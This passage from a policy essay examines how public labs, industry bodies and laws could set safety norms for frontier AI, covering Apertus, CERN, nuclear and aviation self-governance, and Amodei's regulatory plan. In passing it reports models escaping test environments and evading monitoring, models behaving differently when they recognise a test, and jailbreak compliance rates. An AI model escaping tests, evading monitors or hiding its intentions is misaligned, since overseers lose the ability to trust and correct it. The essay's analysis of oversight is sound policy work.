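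The team also tried to stop the model from reproducing its training text verbatim. Models are ordinarily trained to predict every token in a passage. The team instead skipped about 2% of tokens, so the model was not trained to predict them. A fixed rule chose which tokens to skip based on the 50 tokens before each one. This was meant to make the model's output diverge from the original text at those points. To test the method, the researchers added passages from old books to the training data, some of them 128 times. Apertus generally reproduced them no better than passages that were not in the data. The exceptions were famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. Copies of these on the web have different line breaks, so the rule skipped different tokens in each copy and the model could learn the whole passage.

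The universities published the model's weights, training code and intermediate versions, along with the scripts that rebuild its training data. They also published a charter of 11 principles for the model's behaviour and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. Excluding neutral answers, 97% of responses agreed with the principles, but the sample is so small that this is only a rough check.

The team did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out. It left that protection to whoever deploys the model. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the larger Apertus model complied about 32% of the time, compared with 11% for a similar-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba and 49% for one of Google's open-weight models. The team also tested by hand for help with weapons and found nothing it thought should delay the release.

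### How far behind it is

The table compares Apertus with three earlier models, using percentage scores from Hernández-Cano and colleagues. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models. OLMo 2 comes from an American nonprofit and is less than half the size of the others.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
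| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |

Apertus did beat Llama at translating Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. Elsewhere it was well behind companies' models of the same size, and those were not the companies' best. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, estimates that it was about two years behind the leading American models at its launch, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

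The opt-outs probably explain little of this gap, since they removed less than a tenth of the text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most rival models, unlike Apertus, had gone through an extra stage of training on problems with checkable answers, which improves performance in mathematics and programming. The team also suspects that it set one of the main training settings too low, but did not have time to check.

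On 24 July 2026 the three institutions released Apertus 1.5, which accepts images and audio and can reason before it answers. They made it by training the old model further, using another 2 trillion tokens for the larger version. In the model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative promised to respect opt-outs "where possible" and left the benchmark results to a later technical report. The Zurich agency Liip compared Apertus 1.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, in *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*. Liip told Ibrahim that Apertus had improved but still lagged behind commercial models at limiting its answers to what the sources support.

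Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich describes the project's aim in the CSCS release (2026) as trustworthy AI that organisations can build on, and the project's leaders say they are not trying to catch up. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a company, and a Basel news site uses it to search parliamentary transcripts. Ibrahim reports four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

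### BLOOM's licence and OLMo's data

More than 1,000 volunteer researchers built Apertus's predecessor, BLOOM, in a project called BigScience and released it in July 2022. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinated the work, and the French state provided time on its Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but was trained on only about 366 billion tokens of text. By the same formula, training it took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, a seventeenth of what Apertus used.

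BLOOM's licence allowed anyone to download and adapt the model but banned certain uses, including giving medical advice and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. It required anyone who passed on a modified version to pass on the bans as well. Critics objected that this was not open source, because an open-source licence may not discriminate between uses. The bans are also hard to enforce, since the model's developers have no way of knowing what someone does with a copy on a private computer.

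Companies copied BigScience's licence. Stability AI supported the release of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, in August 2022 under a licence adapted, according to its text, from BigScience's work. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff et al., 2024) counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with licences of this kind by the end of 2023. The count shows that the wording spread, but not that anyone gave up a harmful use because of it. Apertus returned to an ordinary open-source licence, though users of version 1.5 must also accept a separate acceptable-use policy.

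The closest American equivalent is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The institute is a private nonprofit, but it trained part of the first version, in 2024, on a public supercomputer in Finland. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation promised the institute $75 million over five years to build open models for science, and the chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million. The institute publishes OLMo's training data outright, and OLMo outperforms Apertus in English and mathematics, which suggests that openness alone does not make a model weak.

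### Whether companies followed

EPFL's Martin Jaggi called Apertus a "blueprint" for trustworthy AI in the university's launch statement, *Apertus*. Apertus can set a norm only if others build on it. AI Singapore, a public programme, has adapted it for South-East Asian languages. Proton, a Swiss privacy company, is passing on feedback that its users volunteer, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Neither case involves a leading developer changing how it treats data. Nvidia published most of the training data for one of its models in August 2025, but that was two weeks before Apertus came out.

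The EU's AI Act allows a rough comparison between the effects of example and legal compulsion. Since 2 August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the European Commission could not enforce this until 2 August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found five, none from a major company (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, to which two of the three belong, had found 39, including some from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

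Most of the summaries appeared only when fines became possible, eleven months after Apertus was released. Apertus may still have helped indirectly, by making it harder to argue that disclosure is impractical. But the companies disclosed little. The laboratory complains that they use phrases such as "may use" and that no company lists the websites it crawls.

AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave Apertus 1.5 only a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The model's summary mentions crawlers but gives no details about them. These grades are for the form, and the Swiss team publishes far more about its data elsewhere than the companies do. Still, other developers are more likely to copy a form if the people promoting openness have filled it in properly.

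### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy has much larger computers than the Swiss and a different purpose. In November 2025 President Trump ordered it to start the Genesis Mission, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research. On its page *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the Department promises "the world's most powerful scientific platform".

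By July 2026 the Genesis Mission was a $5 billion effort involving several agencies (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). NIST joined in August through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). New awards in October brought the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research money to it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

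AI companies are partners in this work. In December 2025 the Department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October 2026 these three, Nvidia, AMD and others contributed $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The companies presumably value the credits at their own prices, but the gift is still nearly half the size of the government's effort. A laboratory that relies on a company's free tools may find it awkward to publish faults in those tools.

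Safety is a small part of the mission. The order's security rules cover data protection and the vetting of outside users, but not how a company should test a model before release. The laboratories' best-known safety work with an AI company is separate from the mission. In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department responsible for nuclear weapons, built a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations or medicine. It classified about 96% of test questions correctly, and Anthropic began using it on Claude's conversations.

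The nuclear filter did change what a company does. The laboratories contributed knowledge that Anthropic could not lawfully have acquired alone, because much of it is classified, and they did not need a competitive language model to do so. Their influence was more like that of NIST's reference materials than that of Apertus.

### CERN and the web

People who want governments to build AI together often point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve states founded it in 1954 because none of them could afford a large accelerator alone, and it now has about twice as many members. Contributions depend on national income, and Germany pays about a fifth of the total, but each member has one vote on the governing council. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results available.

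CERN also gave away the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it there in 1989 to help physicists share documents. On 30 April 1993, two CERN directors signed a statement placing the basic software in the public domain, so anybody could use or change it without paying. Gopher, a rival system from the University of Minnesota, was then more popular, but that spring the university announced that some users would have to pay for its server software, and developers moved to the web.

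There were other reasons besides the free release. Mosaic, the browser that made the web easy to use, came out the same year from another publicly funded centre, at the University of Illinois. CERN also soon gave up its leading role. A new consortium took over responsibility for web standards in 1994, while CERN concentrated on its next collider. CERN had released the web before any company had much to lose from it, whereas Apertus entered a field where companies were already well ahead.

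### A laboratory that judged its own risk

Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it might create microscopic black holes or other objects that would destroy the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, four of them its own staff, to examine the question. They relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit the atmosphere.

The collider was designed to smash protons together with a combined energy of 14,000 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so it needs much more energy for an equally violent collision. With a proton's mass at 0.94 GeV, the energy needed is:

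14,000² ÷ (2 × 0.94) ≈ 100 million GeV

The group estimated that about 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays of at least that energy had struck the Earth in its history. The collider's two main experiments would together produce about 2 × 10^17 collisions. The Earth had therefore survived more than 100,000 times as many collisions as the experiments would produce.

This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also in CERN's group, answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, and that old stars of both kinds still exist. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's council endorsed the conclusion.

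Some critics accepted the physics but objected to the procedure, because CERN had spent billions on the machine, its employees wrote most of the review, and its treaty protects it from lawsuits in national courts. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a very small estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose a review puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is wrong, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the review's estimate.

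CERN's case withstands the objection about self-assessment better than most, because it had two independent lines of evidence from nature. A public AI laboratory would have nothing comparable, since no natural process has already run advanced AI systems billions of times. It would have to rely on its own tests and judgement, so the objection would be stronger.

### Proposals for a shared AI laboratory

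Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ mainly in what the laboratory would do with its models. In 2023 LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes training data, petitioned governments for a shared centre that would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips and release its models openly. The chips alone would have cost about $3 billion at the time, at roughly $30,000 each.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a more detailed plan in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). European states and trusted partners would run a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, which would also fund outside teams and restrict access to its riskiest work. The centre estimates the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. That is around €11 billion a year, about eight times CERN's annual budget.

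In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made the most far-reaching proposal. The laboratory they proposed would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI, and states would ban such work everywhere else.

Europe has mostly funded computing. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared them to CERN. In November 2025 it began a €107 million pilot called RAISE to support AI in science. Neither created a treaty-based laboratory with its own staff. Public model builders cooperate more informally, and the teams behind several open models met at a summit in September 2026 (Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*).

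Critics of a shared laboratory object that keeping up with companies would cost too much. Four American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres. Supporters reply that a laboratory can do useful safety research on models a generation behind. The Apertus experiments on memorisation, for example, needed only a model that the researchers fully controlled. But AISI tested the newest models and found that agents were becoming harder to monitor, which a laboratory two years behind would have missed.

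Public pay scales cannot match the best offers from companies, but this is a smaller obstacle to hiring than it appears. A treaty organisation can set its own pay scales, and CERN's staff pay no national income tax on their salaries. AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Critics also worry that another well-funded developer would intensify the race between companies. MAGIC would avoid this by ending the race, which would require the United States and China to shut down their own companies' most advanced work. The Brussels plan doesn't require this and instead depends on the laboratory choosing safety over speed. That choice is easier for a body with no shareholders, but member states would be funding the laboratory partly to catch up with America, and the AEC's history shows that safety research can suffer when its sponsor favours a particular project.

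The hardest objection to a shared laboratory is that if it released the weights of a leading model, attackers could use the model's dangerous capabilities. Apertus's developers could release everything because their model was far from the frontier. A laboratory that reached the frontier would have to keep its weights secret and probably vet its staff by nationality, as weapons laboratories do. It could still publish its safety methods and test results, but it could not copy CERN's treaty unchanged.

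## Arguments over a public role in setting norms for frontier AI

The case for letting public research bodies help set norms for frontier AI depends on four claims: companies spend too little on safety knowledge that their competitors could also use, outsiders can measure what matters, a public body can be independent enough for others to believe its results, and companies will change what they do because of those results. Each claim is partly true. Where one fails, an industry-run body or a law with penalties may work better.

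### Knowledge that competitors can use

A company that develops a good test for dangerous behaviour pays the whole cost, but every developer that learns of the test benefits. Suppose the test costs £10 million and would save each of six developers £3 million. Together they would save £18 million, yet none would pay for it alone. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats evaluation as a public good and compares it with clinical research, where private incentives also conflict with public welfare.

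Competition can also lead companies not to prioritise safety, warns *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, largely agrees, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

But Amodei also thinks competition can raise standards. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This rewards practices that recruits and customers can see. It gives companies little reason to fund less visible work, such as experiments that fail or research on a weakness that a company finds in its own product and suspects in everyone else's. Companies could share the cost of such work, so underinvestment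 justifies a public laboratory only if they do not.

### What outsiders can measure

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* raises a difficulty for the second claim. AI changes so fast that what an audit before release needs to check keeps changing, and people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness standards.

NACA's engineers solved a similar problem by checking their measurements against pilots' opinions. AI testers have a comparable check for some dangers. For example, if a model builds a working attack on a browser, testers know it has that ability. But they have almost nothing to compare a loss-of-control score with, because few AI systems have escaped control and none has caused a catastrophe. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Outsiders can therefore measure a model's ability to do harm fairly well but are much less able to predict whether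 it will stay within its limits.

### Independence without obedience

A government that pays for a testing body can also stop it from publishing, as the White House did when it halted the American centre's public reports on AI models in June 2026. The usual reply is that careful design can prevent this. A statute can fix a body's purpose, and a duty to publish on set dates, like the one behind NASA's quarterly reports on pilots' mistakes, makes it obvious when a report is withheld. Such protections can make a body independent, but neither the British nor the American one has them.

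The fourth claim, that companies will follow the findings, is the weakest. In the older cases, public bodies usually had help from a large customer or funder. The wartime military bought most American aircraft, and NIH paid for most genetic research. AI companies raise their own money, and most of their customers are private. Researchers used company disclosures to score 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 52%, and 11 companies scored zero for securing their model weights. Some may have protected their weights without saying how, but outsiders could not tell.

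Courts can also press companies to adopt safety norms. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, although few tug owners supplied them. If a public body publishes a cheap test that catches a serious fault, a company that skipped the test may struggle to convince a judge that it took reasonable care. This pressure comes only after someone has been harmed, and it would be of little use after a catastrophe.

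### An institute run by nuclear operators

The main alternative is for companies to set norms together. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds that such efforts are rare, mostly because few powerful technologies have both civilian and military uses, and governments developed many of those. Nuclear power is one of the best-documented examples.

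In October 1979 the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. About every two years INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch the operators at work and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5.

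INPO does not publish its ratings. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), it showed them, plant by plant, to the industry's assembled chief executives. An executive whose plant came last had to sit among people who knew that an accident there could close their reactors too. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so plants with bad ratings pay more.

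Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. American plants' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. These gains were not all due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram also found that deregulating electricity markets and consolidating plants under fewer owners raised operating performance by about 10%.

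The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO relied on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board condemning its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure probably helped to remove them, but only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

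Both bodies can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only an inner lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections had caught the damage in time.

### Airlines and a shared database

In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue it. One of its two chairs comes from the industry and the other from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

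CAST's analysts review accident reports, list what went wrong and estimate how much risk each possible remedy would remove. Members then agree on which remedies to adopt. One of the first was a system that compares an aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and warns the crew if they are about to fly into a hill. The large airlines began to install it voluntarily, and in 2000 the FAA made it compulsory, which extended it to operators that had not volunteered.

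According to the FAA, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Newer aircraft account for some of the drop, and fatal accidents are so rare that a single crash can change the figure greatly. In February 2009, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded by requiring new co-pilots to have more experience.

Public bodies supplied much of what CAST needed. The National Transportation Safety Board provided the accident reports. Since 2007, airlines have pooled data from their flight recorders and confidential reports in a system run by MITRE, a nonprofit that operates a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for the FAA. The airlines accept this because MITRE removes identifying details and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish them.

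Having data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In records available to the FAA before the collision, investigators found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when an airliner and a helicopter came within a nautical mile of each other near the airport, with less than 400 feet between them vertically.

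### The Frontier Model Forum

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power. It argues that industry groups can make good use of companies' expertise and resources, and makes recommendations to both the groups and national regulators. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), arguing that AI companies mostly work on safety separately and wait for something to go wrong.

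The nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, they signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. A company that receives the information may use it only for purposes such as improving safeguards or evaluations.

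The Forum reports that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in its first year, but gives no examples or figures. Its agreement does roughly what the airlines' database does but leaves out what made INPO effective, since the Forum mentions no inspections, ratings or insurer that raises premiums. Its six members do not include SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, or any Chinese developer.

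American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so their managers could teach each other to run reactors without losing customers. AI companies compete directly, and some of the safety knowledge they could share would also help a rival build a more capable model. Companies that agree to slow down together may also be breaking competition law. In September 2026, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, Congress already had an antitrust bill that the companies wanted, but the House was due to vote that week on a bill about electricity costs.

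### What historical comparisons are good for

No single historical case fits all AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, compares four technologies and matches each to a different kind of AI:

- Nuclear governance may suit AI that could cause broad harm, needs large resources and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor.
- Internet governance may suit AI that poses minimal risks.
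- The approach to genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain but potentially very dangerous.
- Encryption is a model to apply only with caution.

A single model can move from one of these groups to another. While a company trains it, the model depends on thousands of chips in a few buildings. Once the company publishes the weights, the model is more like a laboratory technique that anyone can copy.

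Comparisons with nuclear weapons attract the most criticism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes mainly from companies. Experts also disagree far more about its risks than about those of nuclear weapons. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can show, before anyone copies a policy that worked for reactors, that the policy depended on a feature AI lacks.

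Several works in Hatz's review warn against secrecy. One argues that it can damage an organisation's ability to deliberate and undermine the trust that cooperation depends on. Another concludes from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that secrecy would provide little extra time for safety work.

Some AI executives have proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian who studies the agency, writes that states adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to accept, which were not always the most reliable (Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). They also had to negotiate the line between safe and dangerous uses, because the technology itself did not determine it. Any threshold for a dangerous AI model will likely have to be negotiated too.

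### Research centres as independent assessors

Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and may also decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to assess the evaluation standards, while federal agencies keep the final decision. The government already uses outside assessors to check the security of cloud services before agencies buy them.

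Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) do not depend on money from the developers, and those named in the proposal already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The proposal would therefore not need a new institution, though it would take time and money. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive a model early.

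These centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which sponsors all four centres the proposal names. One of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, is sponsored by the NSA. A centre with a civilian sponsor, such as a Department of Energy laboratory, would be a more convincing check on the NSA. In October 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee published a letter from a Democratic and a Republican senator in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The letter asked for the national laboratories to have the capacity to test AI models, and for the centre at NIST to have a larger budget and more expertise.

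### A legal right to see the model

The European Union already has a right of access to general-purpose models under Article 92 of its AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when the information a company has provided is insufficient or when the office is investigating serious risks. It can require access through the model's interface or to its source code, and it can appoint outside experts. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access.

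A law of this kind must specify how much access testers get. Testers can use the public version of a model to find faults that any customer might encounter. They need a version with the filters off to measure its full ability, and they need its written reasoning, and perhaps its weights, to check whether it hides its intentions. Each increase in access raises the damage that testers could do through a serious mistake, such as the one the British institute made in July 2026.

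The European law covers models that companies put on the European market. A company can avoid it by keeping its best model for internal research or for American customers, and no national law can fully prevent this.

### Confidential reports of incidents

The Frontier Model Forum separates information sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, which the law usually requires after a specific event. It thinks near misses belong with voluntary sharing and warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report.

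California and New York have made incident reporting compulsory. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office can keep the reports out of public records. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. These laws should bring serious events to the government's attention, but they give no one an incentive to report mistakes that did no harm.

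A reporting scheme modeled on NASA's would need a recipient that cannot punish anyone and a guarantee that regulators would not use the reports, except in cases of crime or serious harm. There would be many incidents to report. The two senators' letter refers to companies and researchers examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or did other unexpected things.

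Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands by removing names and dates, but a detailed account of an unusual failure in a frontier model might fit only one or two companies. Letting individual engineers report would help conceal the sender, though not the employer. Engineers would also need legal protection from confidentiality agreements and dismissal.

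### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has since begun to do this, and the accord companies signed at the White House in September encourages something similar. Embedded evaluators can see how a company makes decisions during training, which they could not learn from a test shortly before release.

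Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank examiners matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company that invites an evaluator in can also ask the evaluator to leave.

The public role is stronger in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs and pays at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, and moves them after no more than seven years so that they don't become too loyal to the people they oversee. To copy this for frontier AI, a government would need a law giving evaluators a right of entry, rules on what they may publish, and enough experts willing to work for a public salary.

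### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed turning much of this into law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the plan:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would have to test each frontier model. The government could block a release or a training run after following a defined procedure.
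- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic currently waits 14 days. The difference illustrates Amodei's argument for legislation, since a company that waited three months would fall behind competitors that did not. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

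David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses with small custom models cannot. A size threshold would address much of this objection. California's law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a threshold also exempts the small models that some safety advocates worry about because anyone can download and alter them.

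Critics on the left fear a different kind of capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In September 2026, 20 advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stronger laws.

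Amodei's plan contains much of what these groups want. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new law should not shield companies from lawsuits. This makes the crudest charge of regulatory capture unconvincing, but a company can also gain from details such as the choice of tests. A public body with its own experts could check those details. Without one, legislators would probably have to ask the companies what is feasible.

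Binding standards have drawbacks even without regulatory capture. RAND researchers who compared seven American security regimes warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out, though they also doubted that self-regulation was adequate. Standards written too early can also make the wrong test a legal requirement.

### The position in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted Amodei's five principles or given federal testers a right to see models. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then introduced the most restrictive, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*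 (2026) calls its measures among the most radical in American legislative history. The FFRDC proposal could go ahead without Congress, because the Department of Defense already sponsors the centres.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as an opening for light rules that address the main concerns. The bill to establish the NIST centre in law, which already has bipartisan support, may pass more easily than one creating a power to block training runs.
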